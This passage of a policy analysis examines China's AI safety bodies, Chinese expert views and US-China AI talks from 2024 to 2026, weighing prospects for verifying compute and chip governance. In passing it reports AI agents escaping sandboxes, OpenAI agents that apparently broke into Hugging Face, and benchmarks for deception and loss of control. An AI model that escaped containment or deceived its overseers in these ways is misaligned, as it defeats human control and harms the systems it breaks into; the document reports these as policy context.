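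CnAISDA's launch document is nevertheless bolder than most official texts. It calls for the international community to track the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Stopping a model from operating in another country would require knowing which machines it was running on, so this goal leads naturally to data centres, though the document does not mention them. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems. This may be a translator's choice, but the difference matters for verification because inspectors can check a threshold more readily than a general call for warnings.

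### Who tests Chinese models

The member institutions do the technical work on safety. Shanghai AI Lab, which has government support, trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of tests. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese researchers had previously done little work on dangers such as AI systems strategically deceiving people or helping with weapons of mass destruction. The lab used testing software from the British institute, so China and Britain already share at least some methods.

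Paul Triolo came back from the July 2026 World AI Conference with a favourable view (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). He argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was had asked the wrong question, because Beijing is dividing the job among specialised bodies, as it does in semiconductors and biotechnology. But he sees little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab has legal authority to demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. Such authority is awkward to grant because the laboratory competes with the companies it might have to examine. If Beijing has not yet given a Chinese laboratory this access, it is hard to imagine it giving foreign inspectors access first.

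CAICT has tested models since 2024, and the scope of its published results has varied a lot. Its first benchmark covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". By early 2025 the updates dealt only with hallucination, meaning false statements by a model, as Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026 CAICT expanded the benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this list. The inclusion of loss of control in the benchmark therefore doesn't show that CAICT regularly tests for it.

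TC260, the standards committee behind the Safety Framework, set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security evaluation. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways in which countries could recognise each other's test results. The committee's six priorities for 2026 are more ordinary:

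- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature organisations' AI security is
- services that imitate people
- AI agents
- guardrails
- data protection

The fourth has since produced a 90-page report on agents with eight proposed standards. Drafting standards is the closest any of these bodies comes to making rules. The committee could in principle write a standard for attestation or for metering chips, but neither is among the six priorities.

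### Why CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks

A report that CAICT published in November 2025 gives the clearest Chinese statement of how much priority loss of control deserves. According to Concordia AI, the report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. Risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they do limited harm but happen often, and the technology is already widely used. AI that becomes self-aware or escapes human control gets medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers this unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, though it considers the potential harm very high.

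This is a defensible way for a ministry's research academy to divide up its current work, and CAICT adds that the risk needs long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But the method tends to underrate catastrophic risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak is certain to happen this year, and that loss of control has only a 1% chance but would be 10,000 times as harmful. The expected harm from loss of control would then be 100 times as large, yet its low likelihood and the immaturity of the technology would both lower its ranking. Delay is a particular problem for chip governance because hardened metering would take years to develop and install. A government that waited for the danger to mature would probably have to face it without that hardware.

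CAICT's ranking may already be out of date. It came before Anthropic's Mythos model and the sandbox escapes of summer 2026, and CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark less than three months after the ranking. In the preface to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT also concedes that AI is harder to test than earlier technologies and that traditional management fits it poorly. In response, it proposes a framework for action by industry. Jeffrey Ding notes that the people who wrote the report have ties to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security as well as to CAICT, and that they follow foreign research closely. People near the ministries evidently know the arguments, and many probably just think the danger is further off.

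CAICT is much more specific about cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and found that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Of the outputs, 9.5% could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated nine of the models as medium risk and two as high risk. A ministry can act on figures like these, but so far there are few of them for loss of control.

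### Company commitments and how far they went

Chinese companies have made several rounds of safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers pledged to publish frameworks stating the level of risk at which they would take protective action. Zhipu signed at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge by October 2025, though it also called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

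A domestic version attracted more companies. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more about frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. That month, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing, and the alliance compiled 43 examples on topics such as safety teams, red-team tests (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) and emergency response. The companies volunteered these examples, which did not come from an audit. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents.

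Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near" the level of American ones. He thinks Chinese companies don't add voluntary tests because they already have so many obligations to regulators, mostly about content. According to an interview cited by ChinAI, Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke with laboratories and people close to regulators at the 2026 conference, also found that developers treated safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

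Chinese safety research looks stronger than company practice. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in its May 2024 report, and found that evaluators were paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse. The count reflects what researchers find interesting and can publish, so it is weak evidence of what companies do before releasing a model. Concordia AI also tests advanced models itself. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating, and in August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

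For now, foreign verification would often mean asking Chinese companies to start measuring dangerous capabilities, rather than adding a check on tests they already run. This also weakens the argument that foreign checks are needed because domestic rules are not enough. The Chinese government has not yet required companies to run such tests, so it can still tighten its own rules a good deal before reaching that conclusion.

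### Chinese scientists who fear catastrophe

Some of China's most respected scientists are as alarmed about AI as any in the West. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western experts have issued joint statements warning of existential risk from AI that goes rogue or is used maliciously. Xue had signed two of the three statements by mid-2025. Yao and Xue also helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and has warned the UN Security Council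 of the same danger.

The scientists are probably not saying this just to please foreigners. Yao made that remark in Shanghai, at a conference with heavy official backing, and has little to gain professionally from foreign approval. But a scientist who takes catastrophe seriously may still see no need for inspections this decade if he thinks truly autonomous general AI is far off. Zhang Yaqin, another prominent Tsinghua scientist, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium, but he also expected truly autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years.

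A few experts have proposed powers to stop dangerous AI work. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses extreme risks. In a 2025 report they led for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge proposed international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. China could enact Zhou's proposal on its own, but the international protocols would eventually need a way for one country to confirm that another had stopped, which for large training runs probably means checking chips. Concordia AI noted, however, that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

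### What the policy scholars would accept

Foreign policy specialists tend to be less alarmed than the scientists and more precise about terms. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views several of them published around Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

An essay from CICIR, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, comes closest to the scientists' views. It warns that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, cites Mythos as an example of rapid progress, and argues that only China and the United States can bring the rest of the world towards effective governance. This supports the first two conditions for risk reduction to be a sufficient motive, that the danger is serious and that domestic rules alone can't meet it. The essay proposes "constructive strategic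 stability" between the two powers, which could range from a hotline to a treaty.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) regards misuse by non-state actors as the most promising place to start, and suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, cooperation against AI-enabled fraud, and compatible ways of labelling AI-generated content. Xiao also proposes a joint technical group on evaluation and incident reporting for malfunctioning AI systems, and emergency contact points between agencies. These steps are sensible, and none would require either country to open its data centres to outside inspection.

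Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, wants to build on the 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans should control nuclear weapons. Sun would extend it to Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers, and add detailed rules on assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so China and the United States would have to agree on red lines for its use there. Sun also wants the two countries to jointly assess the risks of losing control of AI agents and of terrorists misusing AI.

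Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai has set out the conditions that matter most for chip governance, the first of which is reciprocity. Cai supports mutual exchange on incidents, evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. That condition would rule out a location check or an expiring licence that the United States designed and held the keys to, even if it made everyone safer, but not necessarily inspections that both countries designed and underwent.

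Cai's second principle narrows that opening. Cai wants cooperation to deal with specific dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control in autonomous systems and nuclear red lines, and does not want AI security to become a general excuse for treating civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services as security matters. Most large AI data centres serve civilian customers, many of them through the cloud, so routine checks there are close to what Cai warns against. The third principle is that governance must include developing countries and not be limited to a few members. A bilateral inspection deal could satisfy the first principle but not the third, at least until other countries joined.

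Cai does not speak for the government, but this position is close to the official one and shows where resistance would probably arise. Cai accepts that loss of control is a risk worth cooperating on, but objects to who writes the rules and how far they reach. On this view, stronger evidence of danger would not by itself make an American design acceptable.

### Doubts about the danger and about American motives

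Chinese scepticism takes several forms, including indecision. Sheehan asked people involved in the Safety Framework in September 2025 what its new language on misuse and control meant. They replied, in Sheehan's paraphrase, that the topic was on the agenda but "we don't know what we think about it". Sheehan also heard that some officials saw Mythos as another cyber problem of the kind they had handled for years, while others seemed shaken.

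Sheehan also thinks that Chinese experts have long been more doubtful than Americans about terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and tentatively suggests that this is because China doesn't feel besieged by foreign terrorist groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, disagreed in the same conversation. He sees the Party as exceptionally preoccupied with worst cases and attributes its relative calm about this risk to assumptions about what AI can do. Demonstrations of dangerous capability would change far more minds in Beijing if Gewirtz is right than if Sheehan is. The Chinese literature on such misuse grew in 2026, which fits Gewirtz's account a little better, although American interest in the subject may also have encouraged that growth.

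The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several argued that if Washington really cared about safety it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of chips test less. The argument has some merit, since safety tests do use chips. But the same laboratories regard safety as a compliance burden, and they might spend extra chips on better models instead of on tests. Xiao makes the milder complaint that a shift in Britain and the United States from AI "safety" towards AI "security" has made cooperation harder by drawing the subject into geopolitical rivalry.

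Chinese suspicion of containment therefore seems to be mainly about the proposed remedies, and chips are the remedy where China already feels most constrained. Graylin concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support in China, but that joint work against criminals and terrorists in the cyber, biological and chemical fields may do better. That is discouraging for chip governance, which is best suited to addressing loss of control.

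### What Chinese experts write about computing power

A few Chinese experts discuss limits on computing power. The most direct discussion is in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of six essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors that Xiao's centre published in March 2026. In one essay, Sun proposes bringing highly capable models and "key equipment" (关键设备) into multilateral export controls. Sun even sees some merit in a US rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of advanced AI chips and model parameters. Sun writes that such rules mostly serve competition but can also keep powerful models away from unidentified users. Sun wants cloud companies to check the background of customers who train large models, and suggests borrowing from an American scheme that approves trusted buyers in advance.

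This position is striking for a Tsinghua researcher because Beijing strongly objects to US export controls. It still falls short of accepting chip governance, since export controls and limiting sales to approved buyers don't govern how people use the chips. Background checks by cloud companies come closer, because they apply to chips already in service, including Huawei's. But China could require its own companies to run these checks without reporting anything to anyone, and in Sun's essay the checks are meant to stop terrorists, not to reassure Washington about what Chinese laboratories are training.

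Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the same centre, takes nearly the opposite view. Zheng argues that nuclear non-proliferation methods don't transfer well to AI because models, data and computing power are spread widely through the civilian economy. Simple limits on quantities or materials therefore can't work, in Zheng's view. This argument is persuasive for misuse, which may require only a handful of chips, but much weaker for the largest training runs, which need too many chips in one place to be easily hidden. Zheng also sees an advantage in US-China cooperation on misuse because neither side would have to limit the other's AI development. Many forms of chip governance would lack that advantage.

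Qi Haotian of Peking University would prioritize stronger institutions, coordination between regulators and technical safeguards over broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. Qi prefers to start with small steps, such as both countries adopting the same basic safeguards in parallel, and build trust through practice. This process might eventually lead to inspections, but Qi does not propose them.

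Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai goes furthest on enforcement, calling for a binding global mechanism with provisions to ensure compliance. Lu cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The mechanism would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models and for the transparency of algorithms, so its regular assessments would cover software rather than chips.

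AI Frontiers reports that Chinese and foreign experts also discussed technical verification on CnAISDA's panels at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, probably before many listeners who were new to the idea. A year later, several of Graylin's contacts said without being prompted that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, perhaps with a link to the UN. As Graylin describes it, the proposal concerns how to test models rather than the inspections the nuclear agency is known for. Such a body could later take on checks of data centres, and China would find it easier to accept than an American scheme. This writing offers little support for the third condition, that chips are the right point of control. Sun comes closest to supporting it, while most of the others would control models and their uses.

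### Who talks to foreigners and who decides

Most of this evidence comes from people who regularly meet foreigners. The essays on non-state actors grew out of meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Two of the six essays first appeared on the Brookings website. Dialogues on AI risk attract people who think the risk is worth discussing, and a visitor can easily assume that they represent Chinese policy circles in general.

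The distortion can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 people who influence Chinese technology policy fear an AI catastrophe. If 40% of them attend dialogues with foreigners, and 5% of the other 900 do, the foreigners will meet 40 people who are afraid and 45 who are not. They would conclude that nearly half of China's policy community shares their fear, when only 10% does. The dialogues can also make this fear seem rarer than it is, since the authorities may prefer to send people who will defend open source and China's right to develop.

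Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist groups have the knowledge about frontier risks while the government has the power to act. Graylin reports a similar divide among more than 1,500 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026. Most submissions from non-governmental groups put safety first, whereas governments put building capacity first. In China, the people closest to regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The *digital rights report july 2026* from Human Rights in China cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. An official who has spent years on such standards may understand a proposal for "AI safety" inspections quite differently from Yao.

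Opinion surveys could help with this problem, but in China they would need careful reading. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and Triolo notes that it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control. Someone worried about AI *anquan* could be thinking of hackers, unrest or extinction, so survey questions would have to name the specific event. People may also be cautious about answering. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk observes that the Chinese public can't openly discuss terrorism or organised crime except when the authorities have announced arrests. Even a poll of AI researchers would not reveal the views of the few officials who could agree to inspections, and nor would a poll of the public.

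The experts do have ways of reaching those officials. Xue advises the State Council, Zhou's working group drafts national standards, and Singer and colleagues thought that Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2025 might reflect the influence of CnAISDA's circle. Xiao's centre does research for government departments and lists the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance among its clients. That list is not exhaustive, but it omits the two bodies that steer the chip industry, which would have the most to lose if foreigners began inspecting Huawei's chips.

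## What China agreed to in talks with the United States, from 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese and American officials held talks on AI in Geneva, and their presidents discussed it at summits in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. China agreed to keep talking, to a principle about nuclear weapons, and to a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. It did not agree to let anyone inspect a data centre or check a chip, but as far as is publicly known, the United States has never asked it to. For each meeting, it matters what the Americans wanted, what China agreed to, what it gave up by agreeing, and whether anyone could verify that it complied.

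### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The first official dialogue went badly. Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to outline the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about US export controls on AI chips. McGuire led policy on China and AI at President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), writing that the two sides had expected different conversations.

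Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a somewhat different account. It reports that a National Security Council director and a State Department envoy led the American team, and that the Chinese team came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department. It says the Geneva talks badly lacked technical expertise, and blames the channel's later collapse mainly on its reliance on generalists. Both accounts may be partly right, since policy officials can lead a delegation that includes experts. But these sources are all American, and McGuire worked on the policy, so a Chinese participant might describe the failure differently.

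The Geneva talks are the clearest case of China asking for something in return for cooperating on AI safety. Singer reports that the United States rejected "chips for safety", a trade of looser export controls for Chinese safety commitments. The demand doesn't prove that China would have refused safety measures without a concession, because a government willing to accept them unconditionally would still ask for something first. It is better evidence of China's priorities, since the Foreign Ministry used much of its first official chance to discuss extreme AI risks with Washington to talk about chips. The talks led to no known commitment, so China gave up nothing and there is no compliance to check.

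### The Lima statement

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but the sentences immediately before and after it do.

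China's own summary of the meeting contained an equivalent line, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that it came in the last sentence of the main body. Much of the rest criticized the United States. The summary set out four "red lines" for Washington: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's "development rights". Beijing could easily invoke its "development rights" against any limit on its computing power.

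The two governments had negotiated the nuclear statement beforehand. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it was the countries' first such statement and that they had been unable to agree on it a year earlier, when the presidents met in Woodside, California (Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). The Lowy Institute cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China towards it. One reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join a declaration in Seoul against the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, so the reason for the shift is unknown.

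China did not get what it had asked for in Geneva. Xi objected to the chip controls again in Lima, and Biden defended them. China therefore appears to have accepted a limit on AI for the sake of safety, without a concession on chips.

The limit constrained China very little, though. A Chinese leader who already intended to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands would not have had to change anything. Asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and that "you need to start somewhere". The statement does not define "human control", so either country could use AI to interpret satellite warnings, rank targets and recommend a strike, provided a person made the final decision, even if that person had only a few minutes and no other source of information.

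The statement needed no inspection because each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. A state that would keep its promise even if the other side cheated has less need to check for cheating. Inspection would also have been extremely difficult, because an inspector would need to see how each country decides on a nuclear launch, which is among its best-kept secrets.

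Limits on AI development are different because a country that slowed a large training run could fall behind a rival that only pretended to do the same, so it would want proof. Sullivan said in Lima that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Chip governance would involve counting and locating chips, which makes it much closer to arms control. The Lima statement shows that China will endorse a safety principle without getting anything in return when complying requires almost no sacrifice.

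### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration in 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of interest in talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their defences. Its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Beijing therefore had two reasons to want talks, because it feared what such models could do and because it wanted access to one. We can't tell from its agreement to talk which reason mattered more.

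Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on AI practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is much vaguer. The Asia Society paper notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. China was evidently keen on the talks, but there is no sign that it accepted Bessent's aim for them.

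Taken literally, the aim of keeping the most capable models from terrorists and criminals would require China to stop publishing those models' parameters. Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. They advise Washington not to press this in the talks, because Beijing would see it as an indirect attempt to make its AI industry less competitive. The protocol also wouldn't necessarily involve chips.

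Some American supporters of the talks had another motive, which Beijing was unlikely to miss. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former US officials arguing that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win over sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose as little as possible.

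### The September talks and the incident channel

The next substantial proposal came on 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad", but China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

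In Geneva the two countries had sent officials with different jobs. This time economic officials led both sides, which removed that mismatch but meant that AI was discussed alongside tariffs and rare earths. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. This makes it difficult to tell what China would have agreed to if AI had been the only subject.

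At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had said that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). His description of China's position is hard to reconcile with Xi's appeal, which was general but asked for more than Trump did.

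Two days later both governments announced a dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and says the next exchange will take place "by" November. China's State Council writes "AI" and "in" November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details.

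China accepted Bessent's idea within a week, even though the talks excluded chip controls. This counts against the view that Beijing will discuss AI safety only as a way to get chips. But China did receive something at the same summit, where the two countries extended a trade truce by two months and continued work on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods. The AI agreement may have been an easy item in a larger package.

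The channel's drawbacks for China depend on how China uses it. A government that reports an escaped model admits that one of its laboratories lost control, and may expose a weakness that others can exploit. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, China can decide for itself which incidents to mention.

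The channel still offers a limited way to check China's behaviour. If a serious incident at a Chinese laboratory became public and Beijing had sent no warning, Washington would know that the channel had failed. Beijing could judge the United States in the same way, and the most obvious recent case would have been the escaped OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. If China did report that a model had escaped, American officials would want to know whether it was still running, and a convincing answer might require data centre records as well as a message. This is probably the most natural way for an incident channel to lead to chip governance, but nobody has publicly proposed it.

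### The November round and the Shenzhen summit

There is no public sign that the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the round was still due. Neither China's official account of the summit two days later nor Bessent's remarks after it mention a meeting of the dialogue, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced one. Officials may have met quietly, or the presidents' discussion may have replaced the round.

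The Shenzhen summit produced two looser understandings, both reported by the American side. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

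China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains neither agreement. On AI, it reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that they will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but does not specify whether the plan will cover AI. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

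The military understanding would be broader than the Lima statement, because it would cover conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons. But it is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment, because only American officials have described it, whereas both governments published the Lima statement. Its terms are also loose. An officer who approves a machine's plan is "involved", and each country can decide which operations are "major". It would be even harder to verify than the Lima statement, since an inspector would have to follow decisions across entire armed forces.

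Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Beijing went ahead with the summit and maintained its call for cooperation on AI risk. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved after the meeting. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

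### McGuire's case for pressure

McGuire, writing before the Beijing summit, accepts that both countries have an interest in stopping a terrorist from using AI to build a biological weapon, and that this will eventually require cooperation. But he argues that Chinese leaders worry mainly about falling further behind the United States and see safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up. His main evidence is the Geneva talks. He also points to Beijing's long reluctance to accept arms control, which some Chinese military strategists describe as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

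McGuire does not think the Lima statement points to a broader agreement. He calls it sensible and important, but says that a real safety agreement would constrain China's development of AI, which Beijing is far less likely to accept. He also doubts that a similar statement could be reached for other weapons, calling nuclear weapons "likely a class of one". Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit need not contradict this view. McGuire argues that neither country would give up the military advantages of AI, and requiring a human to be involved in launching a major operation sacrifices few of them.

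McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. The United States could relax export controls and hope that China kept its promises. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", the option he favours, by closing the loopholes in its chip controls while keeping up a dialogue limited to safety. He estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US companies in 2026, and that tighter controls could widen the US lead to 18 to 24 months.

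The argument is that Chinese leaders would see the gap growing and come to regard American AI as a profound threat to their security. They would then accept limits on China in return for limits, even modest ones, on American AI. They would also comply, because they would expect the United States to use its superior AI to detect and punish cheating.

The first step is plausible, since the state security minister's warning about Mythos in September suggests that advanced American models do alarm Beijing. The later steps are weaker. A United States with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits on itself, and China would know that. China might also respond by investing more in its own chips. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips available to them because China was trying to build its own "chip stack". McGuire says that any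 agreement reached now would be impossible to verify, but doesn't explain why a longer lead would make it possible to see inside a Chinese data centre. Better AI would help analysts interpret intelligence, but it wouldn't give inspectors access to the site.

Even if the plan worked, its success would not clearly show that shared risk is a sufficient motive, because China would be accepting limits out of fear of American power, possibly without much fear that AI itself could escape control. The agreement might then last only as long as the American lead.

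### The case for narrow talks

Like McGuire, Singer rejects "chips for safety" and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. But he thinks the Geneva talks are now a poor guide because Chinese institutions have since begun to take extreme risks seriously. He cites Shanghai AI Lab's tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his own company's. Singer wants the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams. Neither would have to reveal the prompts that extract sensitive information from a model, or specialised biological knowledge that could help an attacker.

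This evidence counters part of McGuire's case by showing that Chinese experts could now hold the conversation that failed in 2024. It is still unclear whether the Chinese government would send them or act on their findings, and the laboratory has no known authority over the companies whose models matter most. Public accounts of the September talks name trade officials rather than people who test models.

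MacCarthy and Schonander propose something still more modest. They object that McGuire treats the dialogue as a negotiation over limits, like arms control. In their version, neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. Technical experts from the two governments would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They would not discuss export controls, pressure on open-source models or Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and offer the Lima statement as a possible model for the outcome.

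They also respond to McGuire's call for pressure, writing that Washington may tighten export controls if it wishes but should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. McGuire too wants to keep the talks and the controls separate, but he sees the controls as leverage for a later safety agreement. Chinese officials who read his essay could reasonably conclude that the talks and the pressure were part of one strategy.

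Events since July have partly favoured the narrower approach. China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel in talks that left out chip controls, which is roughly what Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander thought possible. McGuire could fairly reply that Beijing has so far given up almost nothing for these agreements, and that nobody has yet seen the experts do any work. It is too early to tell whether China negotiates in bad faith, because few of its promises are precise enough for a breach to be clear.

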